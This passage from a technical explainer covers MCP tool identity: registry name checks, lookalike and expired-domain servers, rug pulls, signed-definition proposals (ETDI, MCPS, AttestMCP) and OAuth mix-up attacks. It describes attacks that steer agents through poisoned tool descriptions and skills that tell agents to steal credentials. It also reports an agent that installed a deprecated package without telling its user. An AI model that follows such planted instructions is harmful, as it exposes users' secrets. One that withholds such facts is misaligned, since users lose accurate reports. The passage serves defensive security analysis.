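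This check has to happen in ordinary code. If the client added the words "verified provider: Acme" to the description and left the choice to the model, an attacker could add the same words. The official-sounding descriptions in the experiment were claims of this kind, and they influenced several models.

A verified identity helps much more against misbinding than it did against Invariant's poisoned calculator, whose provider the user had accepted. In misbinding, the user chooses the right provider but the agent goes to another one, and comparing the two providers' identities can detect this.

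The difficult part is writing the rule. "Only Acme may handle the calendar" is easy, but a request to find a good dataset on rainfall has no obvious authorized provider. Deciding whether a tool counts as a calendar tool also takes judgment, and if the client relies on the tool's own description, an attacker can describe the tool as something else. A company with a short list of approved servers can manage this more easily than a person who installs whatever looks useful. A local server runs on the user's own machine and has no domain certificate, so its identity would have to come from the publisher of the package.

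### How the official registry verifies names

The official MCP Registry already does part of this check by requiring publishers to prove that they control the account or domain in a server's name. The registry is still in preview, and its data may be reset before the full release, according to the Model Context Protocol's publishing guide.

A publisher can prove control of a GitHub account by logging in to GitHub. The user `alice` may then publish servers whose names begin with `io.github.alice/`, such as `io.github.alice/weather-server`. Only an organisation's owners may publish under its name. Previously, any member could publish a server under the organisation's name or overwrite an existing one.

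A company can use its domain instead. The owner of `example.com` gets names that begin with `com.example`, the domain written backwards. The owner creates a pair of keys and puts the public one either in the domain's DNS records, which tell other computers where to find the domain, or in a file at a fixed address on its website. To log in, the owner's software signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature using the public key it fetches from the domain. Only someone who can edit the domain's records or its website can set this up, so a stranger can't publish under `com.example`.

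The check ties a server's registry name to an account or a domain, but it leaves several problems unsolved, including typosquatting, the use of a nearly identical name such as the misspelt `mcp-server-filesytem`. Someone who opens a GitHub account called `a1ice`, with a digit in place of the letter l, can prove control of it just as Alice can prove control of hers. The registry's check would correctly confirm that `io.github.a1ice/weather-server` belongs to `a1ice`, but that wouldn't help a user who was looking for Alice's server.

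Verifying a server's name doesn't verify the names of its tools. The attacker in the experiment could have published its server under its own GitHub account, passed the check, and still offered a tool called `data_fetch_and_store`. Unless the client keeps the registry name attached to the tool until the call, the model receives two similar tools and the verified name has no effect. This could well happen, because AI applications are supposed to get their listings from marketplaces that copy from the official registry, not from the registry itself.

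The registry also doesn't inspect what the server does and, according to the guide, never reads the publisher's code. It checks control of a name at the time of publishing, according to the project's documentation on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software written in Go. The account or domain may change hands afterwards.

### Marketplaces that accept anyone

Other marketplaces may check even less. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that it had submitted a test server to 11 of them, as part of a larger study of how MCP starts local servers. According to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, nine accepted it without any review, and only the registry that GitHub manages blocked it. (That leaves one of the 11 unaccounted for.)

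The company calls the server malicious, but the Russian magazine Хакер reports that it was a proof of concept with no real malware. Scans for known malware might therefore have found little, so the test doesn't show that all nine marketplaces would have accepted a harmful program. It does show that getting a listing is easy. Some of the nine had hundreds of thousands of visitors a month, so a listing there could put a lookalike in front of many developers.

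A marketplace that verified names would still have accepted OX Security's server if the company had submitted it under its own name. Keeping out a new publisher with a harmful product requires examining the product.

### Agents that install servers from memory

Sometimes the agent itself chooses which server to install. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a study in which Glow Labs, a security company's research group, examined transcripts of real coding sessions. When developers asked for "a GitHub MCP" or similar, agents sometimes installed an old server that its makers had abandoned. Glow Labs calls this pattern MCPhantom.

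GitHub maintains its own MCP server. In one documented session, the agent instead chose an old example server by Anthropic, whose repository carries a notice that no more security updates will come. The agent appears to have remembered the name from its training data. Glow Labs found the same thing in 98 per cent of the sessions it examined, and in the other 2 per cent the user had asked for the old package by name. The researchers only looked at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the figure does not measure how often agents make this mistake.

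The pattern appeared in several coding applications and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The abandoned packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025 from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, though people and automated systems account for an unknown share of these downloads. Glow Labs also found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who gets the agent to read hostile text can make it start any program on the machine, and the developer's permission to browse the web also covers that call. Nobody has seen an attacker use the flaw. The maintainers declined to fix it because they had archived the server in May 2025.

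These packages would have passed a signature or name check, because they come from the publisher in their name and nobody has tampered with them. The developers got a genuine product from a provider they probably didn't have in mind. A rule that only GitHub may supply GitHub tools would have caught the case in which the agent chose Anthropic's server. For the browser server, it would be more useful to check whether anyone still maintains it.

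Telling the agent to look the package up first may not be enough. In one session, the agent queried npm, found that the package was deprecated (its owners advise against using it), and installed it anyway without telling the user. This is another reason to put the check in the client's code. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, points out that many coding applications already let security software inspect an action before it runs, so a company could block deprecated servers without waiting for anyone else. npm doesn't let owners delete packages that many people still download, so the owners can't remove these servers themselves.

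### Server domains for sale

A remote server's address can also outlive its owner's interest in it. In September 2026, OX Security published a study of 15,465 MCP servers in public registries, which shared 5,095 different hostnames. A hostname is the part of a web address that identifies the machine, such as `mcp.example.com`. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by the company's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, puts the share that no longer led anywhere at 2.3 per cent, or about 117 hostnames. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for between $4 and $12 a year. (The article says that the servers came from five registries, whereas Infosecurity Magazine names three, including the official one.)

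Six is a small number, and the danger depends on how many agents still try to reach those addresses. But an agent that does would see almost no sign that the owner had changed. The address in its settings would stay the same. The new owner could get a valid certificate for the domain, because certificate authorities routinely issue one to whoever controls it. The new owner could also pass the official registry's domain check by adding a new public key to the DNS records. These checks would correctly confirm that the server belongs to the domain's current holder.

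Permissions that the user gave the old server may also remain in force. OX Security tested such lasting approval in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding application. A malicious server requested permission to read a harmless file, the user chose "always allow", and the server later read a file of passwords and keys without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour. The test used a single server whose owner did not change, but if a client stores approvals by the server's address, a sale alone would not trigger a new prompt.

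Buying expired domains is already a business. The security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 being registered again every day in the first half of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. Buyers want an established address's visitors and good reputation. One group had spent an estimated $7 million or more, and used about 400 of its domains to control malware. None of this involved tool servers, but the same buyers could acquire tool servers' expired domains in the same way.

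If the client had pinned the key the old owner used to sign its tool definitions, it would refuse the new owner's tools. Pinning the key in the website's certificate would be less practical, because honest operators replace those keys regularly and each replacement would set off an alarm. Even with a pinned signing key, the client couldn't distinguish an honest provider that had lost its key from a stranger who had bought its domain, so a person would have to contact the provider some other way to find out.

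## Signed tool definitions: ETDI and later proposals

A trusted tool can become malicious even if its provider keeps its domain, because the provider can change the tool after users have approved it. This is called a rug pull. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a tool called Daily Wallpaper. Version 1.0 fetches a picture and sets it as the background, and asks permission to do only that. Weeks later, the provider changes the code on its server so that the tool also searches the user's Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The version number is still 1.0, so the client doesn't ask the user for approval again.

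The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), published in June 2025, is their proposed remedy. It extends MCP so that providers sign their tool definitions and clients ask for approval again when a definition changes. It is also meant to stop lookalike tools. (Bhatt and colleagues call a lookalike "tool poisoning", even when its description contains no hidden instructions.)

### From the publisher's key to renewed approval

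ETDI works in six steps.

1. The provider creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret. Clients get the public key along with the application, from a trusted key registry, or through certificates.
2. The provider writes a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. It can add a hash of the backend's API contract, a formal description of the requests that the service behind the tool accepts.
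3. The provider signs the whole definition and sends the signature with it.
4. The client checks the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or wrong, the client can hide the tool, display a warning or refuse to call it.
5. If the tool is new, the client asks the user to approve it. It then stores the tool's identifier, version and permissions, with a hash of the definition.
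6. When the client next receives the definition, it compares it with the stored record. A higher version number needs new approval, and so does a changed text under the old number.

If the version number is lower than the stored one, ETDI leaves the decision to the client's policy. An attacker might offer an old version to exploit a flaw that the provider has since fixed, so a cautious client would refuse it.

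ETDI describes tool definitions as immutable, so any change requires a new version. But when a client finds new text under an old version number, the paper's sample code records possible tampering and asks the user whether to accept the new text. A stricter client could refuse it, since an honest provider has no good reason to reuse a version number.

### Signing a small definition

Suppose Acme offers a tool for booking meeting rooms. Leaving out the schemas and permissions to keep it short, its definition is:

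`{"description":"Books a meeting room.","name":"book_room","version":"1.0"}`

The fields are in alphabetical order, with no spaces between them, because this is the definition's canonical form. Two programs can write the same JSON data (the text format that MCP uses) in different ways. They may order the fields differently or add a space after every colon, and JavaScript writes the number 1.0 as 1, while Python keeps the decimal. A hash depends on the exact characters, so both sides must agree on a single way to write the data.

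For this example, the hash is the remainder when the number of characters is divided by 33. The canonical text has 74 characters, so its hash is 8. If a program added a space after each colon and comma, the text would have 79 characters and its hash would be 13. The client would reject a definition that nobody had tampered with.

Acme signs the hash with the toy key from the first section, raising it to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder after division by 33:

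8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves the remainder 2.

The signature is 2. The client cubes it, gets 8, and finds that this matches the hash it calculated from the definition.

Now somebody changes the description to "Books a meeting room and sends Eve the guest list." The canonical text grows to 103 characters, and its hash is 4. The old signature still gives 8, so the check fails. (This toy hash, unlike SHA-256, would miss many changes, because a different text can easily leave the same remainder.)

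### Four attacks on the meeting-room tool

Suppose an outsider without Acme's private key made that change by breaking into a machine that passes Acme's definitions on to clients. A client can detect the change by checking the signature. But the outsider can also delete the signature and send the altered text without one. Whether that works depends on how the client treats unsigned tools. If it only shows a warning, some users will click past it.

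An impostor can sign the altered text with his own key. If his public key is 3 and 85 and his private key is 43, his signature for the hash 4 is 64, which is valid under his key. But a client that already has Acme's public key calculates 64³ = 262,144, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 25 instead of 4, so it rejects the claim that the tool comes from Acme. The impostor could instead register as "Acme Rooms" and offer the tool under that name. His signature would then pass, and the user would have to notice that this is a different company.

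If Acme itself is malicious, it can put the sentence about Eve in the first version and sign it, as the provider of Invariant's calculator could have done. The user would see an ordinary request to approve a new tool. Once the user approved it, ETDI would store the hostile definition and protect it against later changes.

Acme might also release the harmless version first and add the hostile sentence in version 1.1. The new signature would be valid too, but ETDI helps here because the new version number makes the client ask the user for approval. A client that had pinned only Acme's key would have accepted the update without asking. The user still has to spot the new sentence, so the prompt should show what has changed. People who get these prompts for every corrected typo will probably stop reading them.

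An attacker who gains control of an honest publisher's release process, as happened at TanStack in May 2026, can produce valid signatures too.

A provider can also get around ETDI without changing the tool's definition, as Daily Wallpaper's provider did. It changed the code on its server, so the old signature remains valid and the stored hash still matches. ETDI's optional hash of the API contract would reveal a change in the requests that the backend accepts, but the backend could upload private files without any such change. Under ETDI's rules, providers should issue a new version when a tool's function changes, but the client can't see the server's code, so it relies on the provider to report its own rug pull.

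### Tokens for tools, and a policy engine

In a variant of ETDI based on OAuth, an identity provider vouches for a tool by issuing a signed token that contains the tool's identifier, its version and the permissions it may request. The client accepts tokens only from identity providers it trusts. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a token shows a service what the client may do. The client no longer needs a separate key for every publisher, and the identity provider can revoke a bad tool's credentials centrally. But anyone who compromises the identity provider can vouch for any tool.

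Bhatt and colleagues also propose a policy engine, a separate program that decides whether to allow each call. They suggest Open Policy Agent or Amazon Verified Permissions. Before a call, the client sends the engine the tool's identity, the action, the resource and context such as the user's department or the purpose of the request. A company might let a reporting tool read `AnnualReport.pdf` only during an audit. Other rules could limit which tools may follow one another, or how deeply calls may nest.

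Such an engine could stop Daily Wallpaper from reading the Documents folder, provided that something intercepts the tool's requests to open files. In the paper's sample code, the client asks the engine about the resource it expects the tool to use. Once a local server is running, it could open other files unless a sandbox or the operating system also checks those requests. Bhatt and colleagues recognise this and want someone to certify that clients and servers send every access through the engine.

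The ETDI paper has accompanying code, published to show that ETDI can be built, but its security analysis relies on argument rather than experiments. The paper reports no attempts to attack the implementation, no measurements of delay and no test of whether users understand the approval prompts. It does list slower calls, key management and confusing prompts among the likely difficulties.

### Why "read-only" is a hint

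The permissions in an ETDI definition are only claims by the provider, and MCP's own annotations have the same weakness. Four of the annotations describe a tool's behavior: whether it only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether the client can safely repeat a call, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If a server omits them, clients should assume that the tool can write, may make destructive changes, isn't safe to call repeatedly, and interacts with the outside world.

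According to the Model Context Protocol post on annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call all annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

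The doubt matters because a client may skip its confirmation prompt for a read-only tool, which gives a malicious provider a reason to lie.

A signed label can still be false. If Acme signs a definition that describes `list_bookings` as read-only, the signature shows that Acme made the claim, and it stays valid even if Acme's code deletes old bookings whenever somebody lists them. Signing does stop others from altering the label, and it lets a client trust only certain providers, such as the company's own internal servers.

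To be sure that the tool only reads, the user needs a control that Acme doesn't operate, such as a separate booking service that enforces a read-only access token. The post likewise distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime must enforce.

### What later proposals sign

Later proposals apply signatures and hashes to other parts of a tool call. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) would have tool authors sign their definitions, and clients and servers sign every message they exchange. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes signing each request an agent makes. AttestMCP (Maloyan and Namiot) uses the capability certificates described in the first section. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) compares each request with a contract that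 the operator has approved, without using signatures.

| Proposal | Data it protects | Who vouches for the data | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | Tool definition, including version and permissions | Provider or identity provider | None reported |
| MCPS | Part of the tool definition, and every message | Tool's author, and each message's sender | None reported |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Each tool request | Operator of the agent | 3.8 to 4.8 ms on average in four scenarios |
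| AttestMCP | Server's capabilities, and every message | Certificate authority for the capabilities | 8.3 ms, or 2.4 ms with a cached certificate |
| ToolContractGate | Approved API file, by hash only | Operator of the agent | 0.18 ms on average |

These delays were measured on different machines and cover different work, so they don't show which design is fastest. Maloyan and Namiot estimate that a language model typically takes half a second to two seconds to respond. All of the delays are small by comparison, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to any of the designs.

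### MCPS: definitions and messages

MCPS gives each client and server an "agent passport", a signed credential that ties a public key to a web address. Organisations called trust authorities issue the passports, and any company can run one. An agent can also sign its own passport, but others must then treat it as unverified. At the second-highest of five trust levels, tool definitions must carry valid signatures and the authority must have checked that the passport's holder controls the address. The highest level adds a check at the time of use that nobody has revoked the passport, and a security audit, which is the only part of the scheme that assesses whether the agent behaves safely.

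Before signing a definition, the author puts it in canonical form using RFC 8785, a standard that fixes field order, spacing and number format. The client stores the definition's hash the first time it sees the tool. If the hash later changes, the client should by default alert the user at the lower trust levels and reject the tool at the two highest. The author can also include the address of the server allowed to offer the tool, which helps the client notice when another server presents the signed definition as its own.

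Systems that sign messages, not just definitions, must deal with replay attacks. If an attacker records an agent's signed request to book a room for $50, they can send the same bytes again, and the signature will still be valid. MCPS therefore adds the time and a random number to every message before signing. The recipient rejects any message whose number it has already seen and, by default, any message more than five minutes old. It can forget a number once the message would be too old to accept anyway, plus a minute to allow for inaccurate clocks.

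According to its abstract, the scheme signs the full tool object, but its signing rules cover only the name, description, input schema and author's address. Because annotations are unsigned, a provider could relabel a tool that deletes files as read-only without changing the hash that clients have pinned. The version and signing date are also unsigned, so a client receiving a tool for the first time can't tell from the signed data whether the author has since replaced that definition.

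Sharif states that a signature shows who wrote a tool, not whether it is safe, and advises that software should not treat the two as equivalent. MCPS is also far from being a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, listed the first version of Sharif's draft as an individual submission, which anyone may make and which has no formal standing. The revised version of 21 August 2026 still negotiates its security settings during MCP's opening handshake. MCP's July release had already removed that handshake, so this part of the draft would need redesigning.

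### Signing each request

Jamshidi and colleagues focus on the agent's outgoing tool calls. Their system turns each tool request into a manifest, a structured record of what the user asked for, the tool and permissions the agent is requesting, and the time. A protected signing component signs the manifest only if it satisfies all the operator's rules. A verifier checks the signature before the tool runs and records the manifest in a log whose entries are linked by hashes, so that changes to old entries can be detected.

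The agent's operator holds the key, so the signature means that the request satisfied the operator's rules. It doesn't identify the tool's publisher. If an attacker changes the request after signing, it will fail the check. But if a poisoned description persuades the model to make a harmful request that the rules allow, the system will still sign it. Jamshidi and colleagues say that they do not try to secure the model's reasoning.

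In four test scenarios, the system rejected between 98.7 and 99.4 per cent of invalid requests, such as expired manifests, altered tool identifiers and attempts to gain extra permissions. Removing signing raised the share of invalid requests that got through from 0.8 to 18.7 per cent, and removing the time check reduced detection of replayed requests from 99.1 to 22.8 per cent.

These figures should be treated with caution because the workloads were synthetic, and the table describing the set-up still contains instructions to "specify" the actual hash function, signature scheme and number of runs. A correct signature check should accept practically no forgeries, so the 0.8 per cent must have got through some other check or resulted from a fault in the set-up. Elsewhere the paper reports that only about 80 per cent of verifications succeeded, largely because information about revoked keys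 spread too slowly. A company might be tempted to turn the checks off if they failed that often.

### A certificate and a shared key

AttestMCP uses digital signatures on its capability certificates and HMACs on its messages. An HMAC is a value calculated from a message and a secret key that both sides share. Maloyan and Namiot call these values "HMAC-SHA256 signatures", but they aren't digital signatures because both sides hold the same key.

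Suppose Acme's server and a client share the secret number 5. The server multiplies a message's hash by 5, divides by 33 and sends the remainder. For a message with hash 8, that is 7. The client does the same calculation to check it. But the client can equally well calculate the right value for a message with hash 4, which is 20, and claim that the server sent it. (A real HMAC mixes the key into the hash in a way that doesn't reveal it, which multiplication would.)

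The client can still use an HMAC to detect messages forged by outsiders, because it knows which messages it wrote itself. But it can't prove to anyone else that a message came from Acme. A digital signature would let it do so, because the public key can check signatures but not make them. This difference matters after an attack, when the user wants to show a registry or a court what the server sent. It matters even more if several clients share one HMAC key, since any of them could then impersonate the server to the others.

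Maloyan and Namiot report the strongest protection of any of these proposals against actual attacks on models. Across 847 scenarios, their proposal reduced the attack success rate from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent. For cross-server attacks, in which one server's text causes harm through another server, the rate fell from 61.3 to 8.7 per cent.

But besides authenticating, AttestMCP marks text from a server so that the client can't mistake it for the user's, and it restricts data flow between servers. In a separate test of those restrictions alone, cross-server attacks succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time when the user had to approve each transfer and 8.7 per cent when the client blocked all transfers. AttestMCP supposedly asks the user by default, yet its result matches the one for blocking all transfers. With all transfers blocked, agents completed only 61.8 per cent of their tasks, down from 94.2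 per cent.

Isolation, then, probably provided much of the protection credited to AttestMCP as a whole. Maloyan and Namiot didn't test the certificates or HMACs by themselves, or try attacks designed to bypass the scheme. They also assumed that users read every approval prompt carefully. They acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't stop a properly certified server from sending malicious content.

### Versioned contracts without signatures

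Gupta's ToolContractGate, from October 2026, starts from an approved OpenAPI file, a standard description of what a web service accepts. For each tool, the operator writes a contract that records the file's SHA-256 hash, the permitted versions, the required permissions, and whether the tool may write or delete. The gate runs ten checks before each call, which would catch, for example, a request that cites the contract for `ticket.create` but names the tool `ticket.close`.

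Gupta tested the gate on 45 constructed cases. It allowed all ten safe ones and flagged all 35 unsafe ones, blocking 29, holding three for review and letting three through with a warning. Checking only the input's form caught eight of the 35 unsafe cases. The results are good, but the unsafe cases broke rules that the gate was built to check, so the test is little evidence that it would catch faults its designer hadn't thought of. The gate also only returns a decision, which the application has to act on.

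The benchmark included no altered API files, so switching off the hash check didn't change the results. In a separate test, Gupta edited an approved file while the gate was running. The gate calculates the hash only at startup, so it didn't detect the change until it was restarted. Because the contract is unsigned, an attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can defeat the check.

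Gupta also acknowledges that a tool's backend can begin writing records while its contract and requests are still marked read-only, and that the gate will let the call through. This is the same rug pull as in Daily Wallpaper. A contract held by the operator is harder for the provider to alter than a label in the provider's own definition, but the gate only compares declarations and does not check what the tool does.

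### Signed cards for whole agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents run by different organisations work together and uses signatures in a similar way to ETDI. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file that gives its name, provider and skills, the address where it accepts requests, and how callers must authenticate. The provider may sign the card, and A2A uses the same standard for canonical form as MCPS.

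The signature is useful because the card contains the address where other agents send requests. If someone changes the address to divert those requests, a client that has the provider's key will detect the change. The client must not accept a key just because the card points to it, since an impostor can sign a false card and point to their own key.

An Agent Card describes a whole agent, whereas an ETDI definition describes one tool. Neither includes the underlying code, so an agent that books travel could start selling its customers' itineraries without changing its card or invalidating the signature. A2A also makes signing optional and, unlike ETDI, does not require users to approve each new version.

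### The mail server that copied its users' mail

`postmark-mcp` was an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. An independent developer, not Postmark, published it, and for 15 versions it worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of every outgoing message. The company Koi Security reported the change in September 2025.

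Signed definitions would probably not have exposed the update. The extra line was in the code that assembled the email, so the developer did not need to change the tool's name, description or input schema. Under both ETDI and MCPS, the definition would still have matched the approved one. The system by Jamshidi and colleagues would have signed the agent's request to email a customer, but the server would have added the second recipient afterwards. ToolContractGate would have received a permitted request to a tool known to send mail.

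Pinning the package to an earlier version, or to its hash, would have done more, because the user would have stayed on the harmless code until someone decided to upgrade. Users could pin and compare this package because it ran on their side, unlike the code of a remote server. However, a pinned package also misses security fixes.

The other measure is to check the publisher before installing anything. A company rule that only Postmark may supply Postmark tools would have excluded the package from the start, without anyone having to predict what version 1.0.16 would do. Checking the publisher wouldn't have helped a user who knew that the author was independent and decided to trust him anyway.

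### Skills that waited

A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent uses to do a task. Its main file, `SKILL.md`, is ordinary text that the agent reads and follows. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes skills as a new kind of software dependency and their marketplaces as "ship-first, secure-later".

In the summer of 2026, attackers copied existing skills and published them under nearly identical names on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers waited until the initially harmless copies had collected enough downloads, then added instructions for agents to steal SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. One family of these skills reached more than 1.7 million installs, though The Next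 Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that this figure counts downloads, not victims.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces activity to a GitHub account called `karli-paperclip`, first seen in public on 2 July. The same account published malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, on 13 and 20 July. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. On 11 July, the account's skills were on skills.sh's trending list. Developers have spent years improving scanners that find hostile code in conventional packages, but those scanners may not recognize the threat in a few sentences asking an agent to collect passwords.

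If skills.sh had required signatures, the attackers could have signed both the harmless copies and the later versions with their own key. A check against the original author's key would have exposed the copies, but only to users who knew which author they wanted. The attackers chose nearly identical names so that people would overlook who the author was.

Pinning could have helped the skill's early users more than pinning only tool definitions would have helped users of postmark-mcp. A skill changes the agent's behaviour through its instructions, and a hash of the whole skill covers both those instructions and any accompanying code. It does not cover further instructions that the skill fetches from a website. A client that had pinned the harmless version would have detected the new text and could have asked the user whether to accept it. But anyone who installed the skill after the change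 would have pinned the malicious version, probably reassured by the harmless version's download count.

Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs had identified. That prevents new installations from those listings, but users have to delete existing copies by hand. Revoking the attackers' key would also stop only new installations, unless clients kept checking the skills they had already installed.

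### Does MCP require signed definitions?

No MCP release, including the current one of 28 July 2026, appears to require signed tool definitions. Sharif's revised draft, published about three weeks later, still lists unsigned tool definitions among the protocol's weaknesses. That draft takes its examples from a 2025 version of MCP, so Sharif may not have checked the new release. But MCPS, ETDI and AttestMCP are all still proposed additions to the protocol, and a server can follow MCP's rules without adopting any of them.

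A company can run these checks today in its own client or in a gateway between its agents and their tools. Gupta mentions a draft proposal to add standard points to MCP where clients and servers can inspect messages. A signature or contract check could run at those points, but someone would still have to decide which keys to trust.

Unsigned servers make it hard for a client to be strict in practice. AttestMCP has a mode that rejects them, one that asks the user each time, and a permissive one that accepts them with a warning. It also records which servers have presented valid credentials, so that it can warn the user if those credentials later disappear. Maloyan and Namiot expect that if most servers remain unsigned, users will choose the permissive mode and the scheme will lose its security benefits.

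## Identities in the Model Context Protocol: the July 2026 authorization rules

MCP doesn't require signatures for tools, but it has detailed rules for logging in to a remote server. These rules build on OAuth and determine which client may use which server, and for which user. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the main page of the rules in the 28 July 2026 revision, makes authorization optional. HTTP servers that support authorization should follow the rules, which don't apply to local servers that use stdio.

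### From the first request to the token

Suppose a user wants an AI application called Desk to read their Acme calendar. Acme's tool server is at `https://calendar.acme.example` and its authorization server is at `https://login.acme.example`. A full login has seven steps.

1. Desk sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it and points to a metadata file that names at least one authorization server. It can also list the permissions that the request needs, such as reading events. So far Desk has checked only the certificate for the tool server's domain.
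2. Desk fetches the authorization server's own metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and for obtaining tokens. It also contains an issuer identifier, a web address that serves as the authorization server's name. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), Desk must reject the metadata unless this identifier is identical to the one it used to find the file.
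3. Desk identifies itself with a client ID. The ID can be a web address such as `https://desk.example/client.json`, where Desk's maker publishes the application's name and the return addresses to which login results may go. The authorization server should fetch that file, and must check that the ID matches the file's address and that the file lists the return address in Desk's request.
4. Desk records the issuer identifier, invents a random secret, and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request includes a hash of the secret and the address of the calendar server. The user logs in, which proves their identity to the authorization server, and approves Desk's request.
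5. The authorization server sends the browser back to Desk with an authorization code, which Desk can exchange for a token. The response should also contain the issuer identifier, and Desk compares it with the one it recorded.
6. Desk sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, again naming the calendar server. The authorization server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 4, so a thief who has intercepted only the code can't use it. This check is called PKCE. If it succeeds, Desk gets its access token.
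7. Desk attaches the token to every request. The calendar server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server.

| Identity | Who checks it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Client | Certificate for its domain |
| Authorization server | Client | Certificate for its domain, and issuer identifier |
| Client | Authorization server | Earlier registration, or a file at the client's web address |
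| User | Authorization server | Login |
| Sender of a tool request | Tool server | Possession of a valid token |

The tool server therefore relies on the authorization server for both the user's identity and the client's.

A server can still confuse two users after a correct login. The July revision removed sessions, so a server that keeps a shopping cart, for example, gives the client a cart ID, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Model Context Protocol guidance forbids servers to treat possession of such an ID as proof of identity, and advises them to store the cart under the user ID from the token. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* (2026), a post by a company that sells login software, warns that developers may overlook this risk because a cart ID doesn't look like a credential.

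### Mix-up: a code sent to the wrong server

A client connected to several tool servers may deal with as many authorization servers, and one of them may be hostile. In a mix-up attack, the client sends the hostile server a code or token issued by an honest one.

Suppose the user also adds a free tool server run by Eve. The server's metadata lists `https://login.eve.example` as its authorization server, so Desk records that issuer and opens the browser there. Eve's authorization server immediately redirects the browser to Acme's login page, keeping Desk's client ID, return address and hash but requesting calendar access. The user sees Acme's real page with Desk's real name on it and approves.

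Acme sends the code to Desk. Desk still treats the login as one to Eve's service, so it sends the code and the secret to Eve. She passes both to Acme and receives a token for the user's calendar. PKCE doesn't help, because Desk itself has given Eve the secret.

The issuer identifier in step 5 can stop this. Acme's response contains `https://login.acme.example`, but Desk recorded `https://login.eve.example`, so Desk must discard the response before sending the code anywhere. The two strings must match exactly, including capitalization and any final slash.

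Eve might try to get around the comparison by publishing metadata with Acme's issuer identifier and her own address for obtaining tokens. Desk would then record Acme's name and find that it matched, which is why Desk must check the metadata in step 2. The Model Context Protocol proposal for issuer validation notes that OAuth's standards already required this check, and that clients that had skipped it might now discover misconfigured servers.

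The rules still leave a gap when Acme's response has no issuer identifier. A client must reject such a response if the authorization server has advertised in its metadata that it always sends one. But in this attack Desk is looking at Eve's metadata, and Eve can leave the advertisement out. Under the rules, Desk then proceeds. Acme's users are therefore protected only if Acme includes the identifier, which the July revision recommends but doesn't require. The maintainers expect to make it compulsory in a later revision.

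*RFC 9207*, the IETF standard behind the check, cites a formal proof that the issuer identifier works against mix-up attacks. The proof is good evidence for the method, but the method can't protect users of a server that doesn't send the identifier.

A client can also send its credentials to the wrong server. Suppose Desk has registered with Acme's authorization server and received a client secret, which works like a password for the application. Somebody then changes the calendar server's metadata to name Eve's authorization server instead. A client that doesn't track which server issued the secret would send it to Eve. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires clients to store such credentials under the issuer that supplied them and never use them with another. This rule protects the secret, but Desk may still register with Eve's server and send the user to her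 login page, because it learns the authorization server's address only from the altered metadata.

### Confused deputy: a trusted server that acts for an attacker

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own authority on the attacker's behalf. In MCP, the deputy is usually a proxy, which is a tool server that passes requests on to another company's service.

Suppose a start-up called Relay runs a tool server in front of a calendar company. Relay uses a single client ID at that company for all its customers. When a user connects to their calendar through Relay and approves the request, the calendar company sets a cookie in their browser to record the approval.

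Later, an attacker registers his own client with Relay and gives his own website as the return address. He sends the user a link that starts a login for this client. When the user clicks it, Relay forwards the browser to the calendar company under its usual ID. The company finds the cookie and skips the consent page. Relay then issues an authorization code and sends it to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can read the calendar through Relay.

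This attack works without impersonating anyone. The user did approve Relay, but not the attacker's client, and the calendar company can't tell the difference because all of Relay's customers share one ID. PKCE doesn't stop the attack because the attacker started the login and knows the secret. The issuer check doesn't help either, because the client is the attacker's own and the code came from the server he expected.

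Before forwarding the browser, the proxy, Relay, must itself show the user a consent page with the client's name, the permissions it wants and the return address to which the result will go. Relay must also remember approvals separately for each client. The attacker can register his client under the name "Desk", so the return address is the most useful item on the page, provided that the user reads it.

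### Tokens that work at one server

A server can also misuse the token that a client gives it. For example, if a company's calendar and weather servers shared an authorization server and accepted the same tokens, the weather server's operator could take the token that Desk sends with each forecast request and use it to read the calendar.

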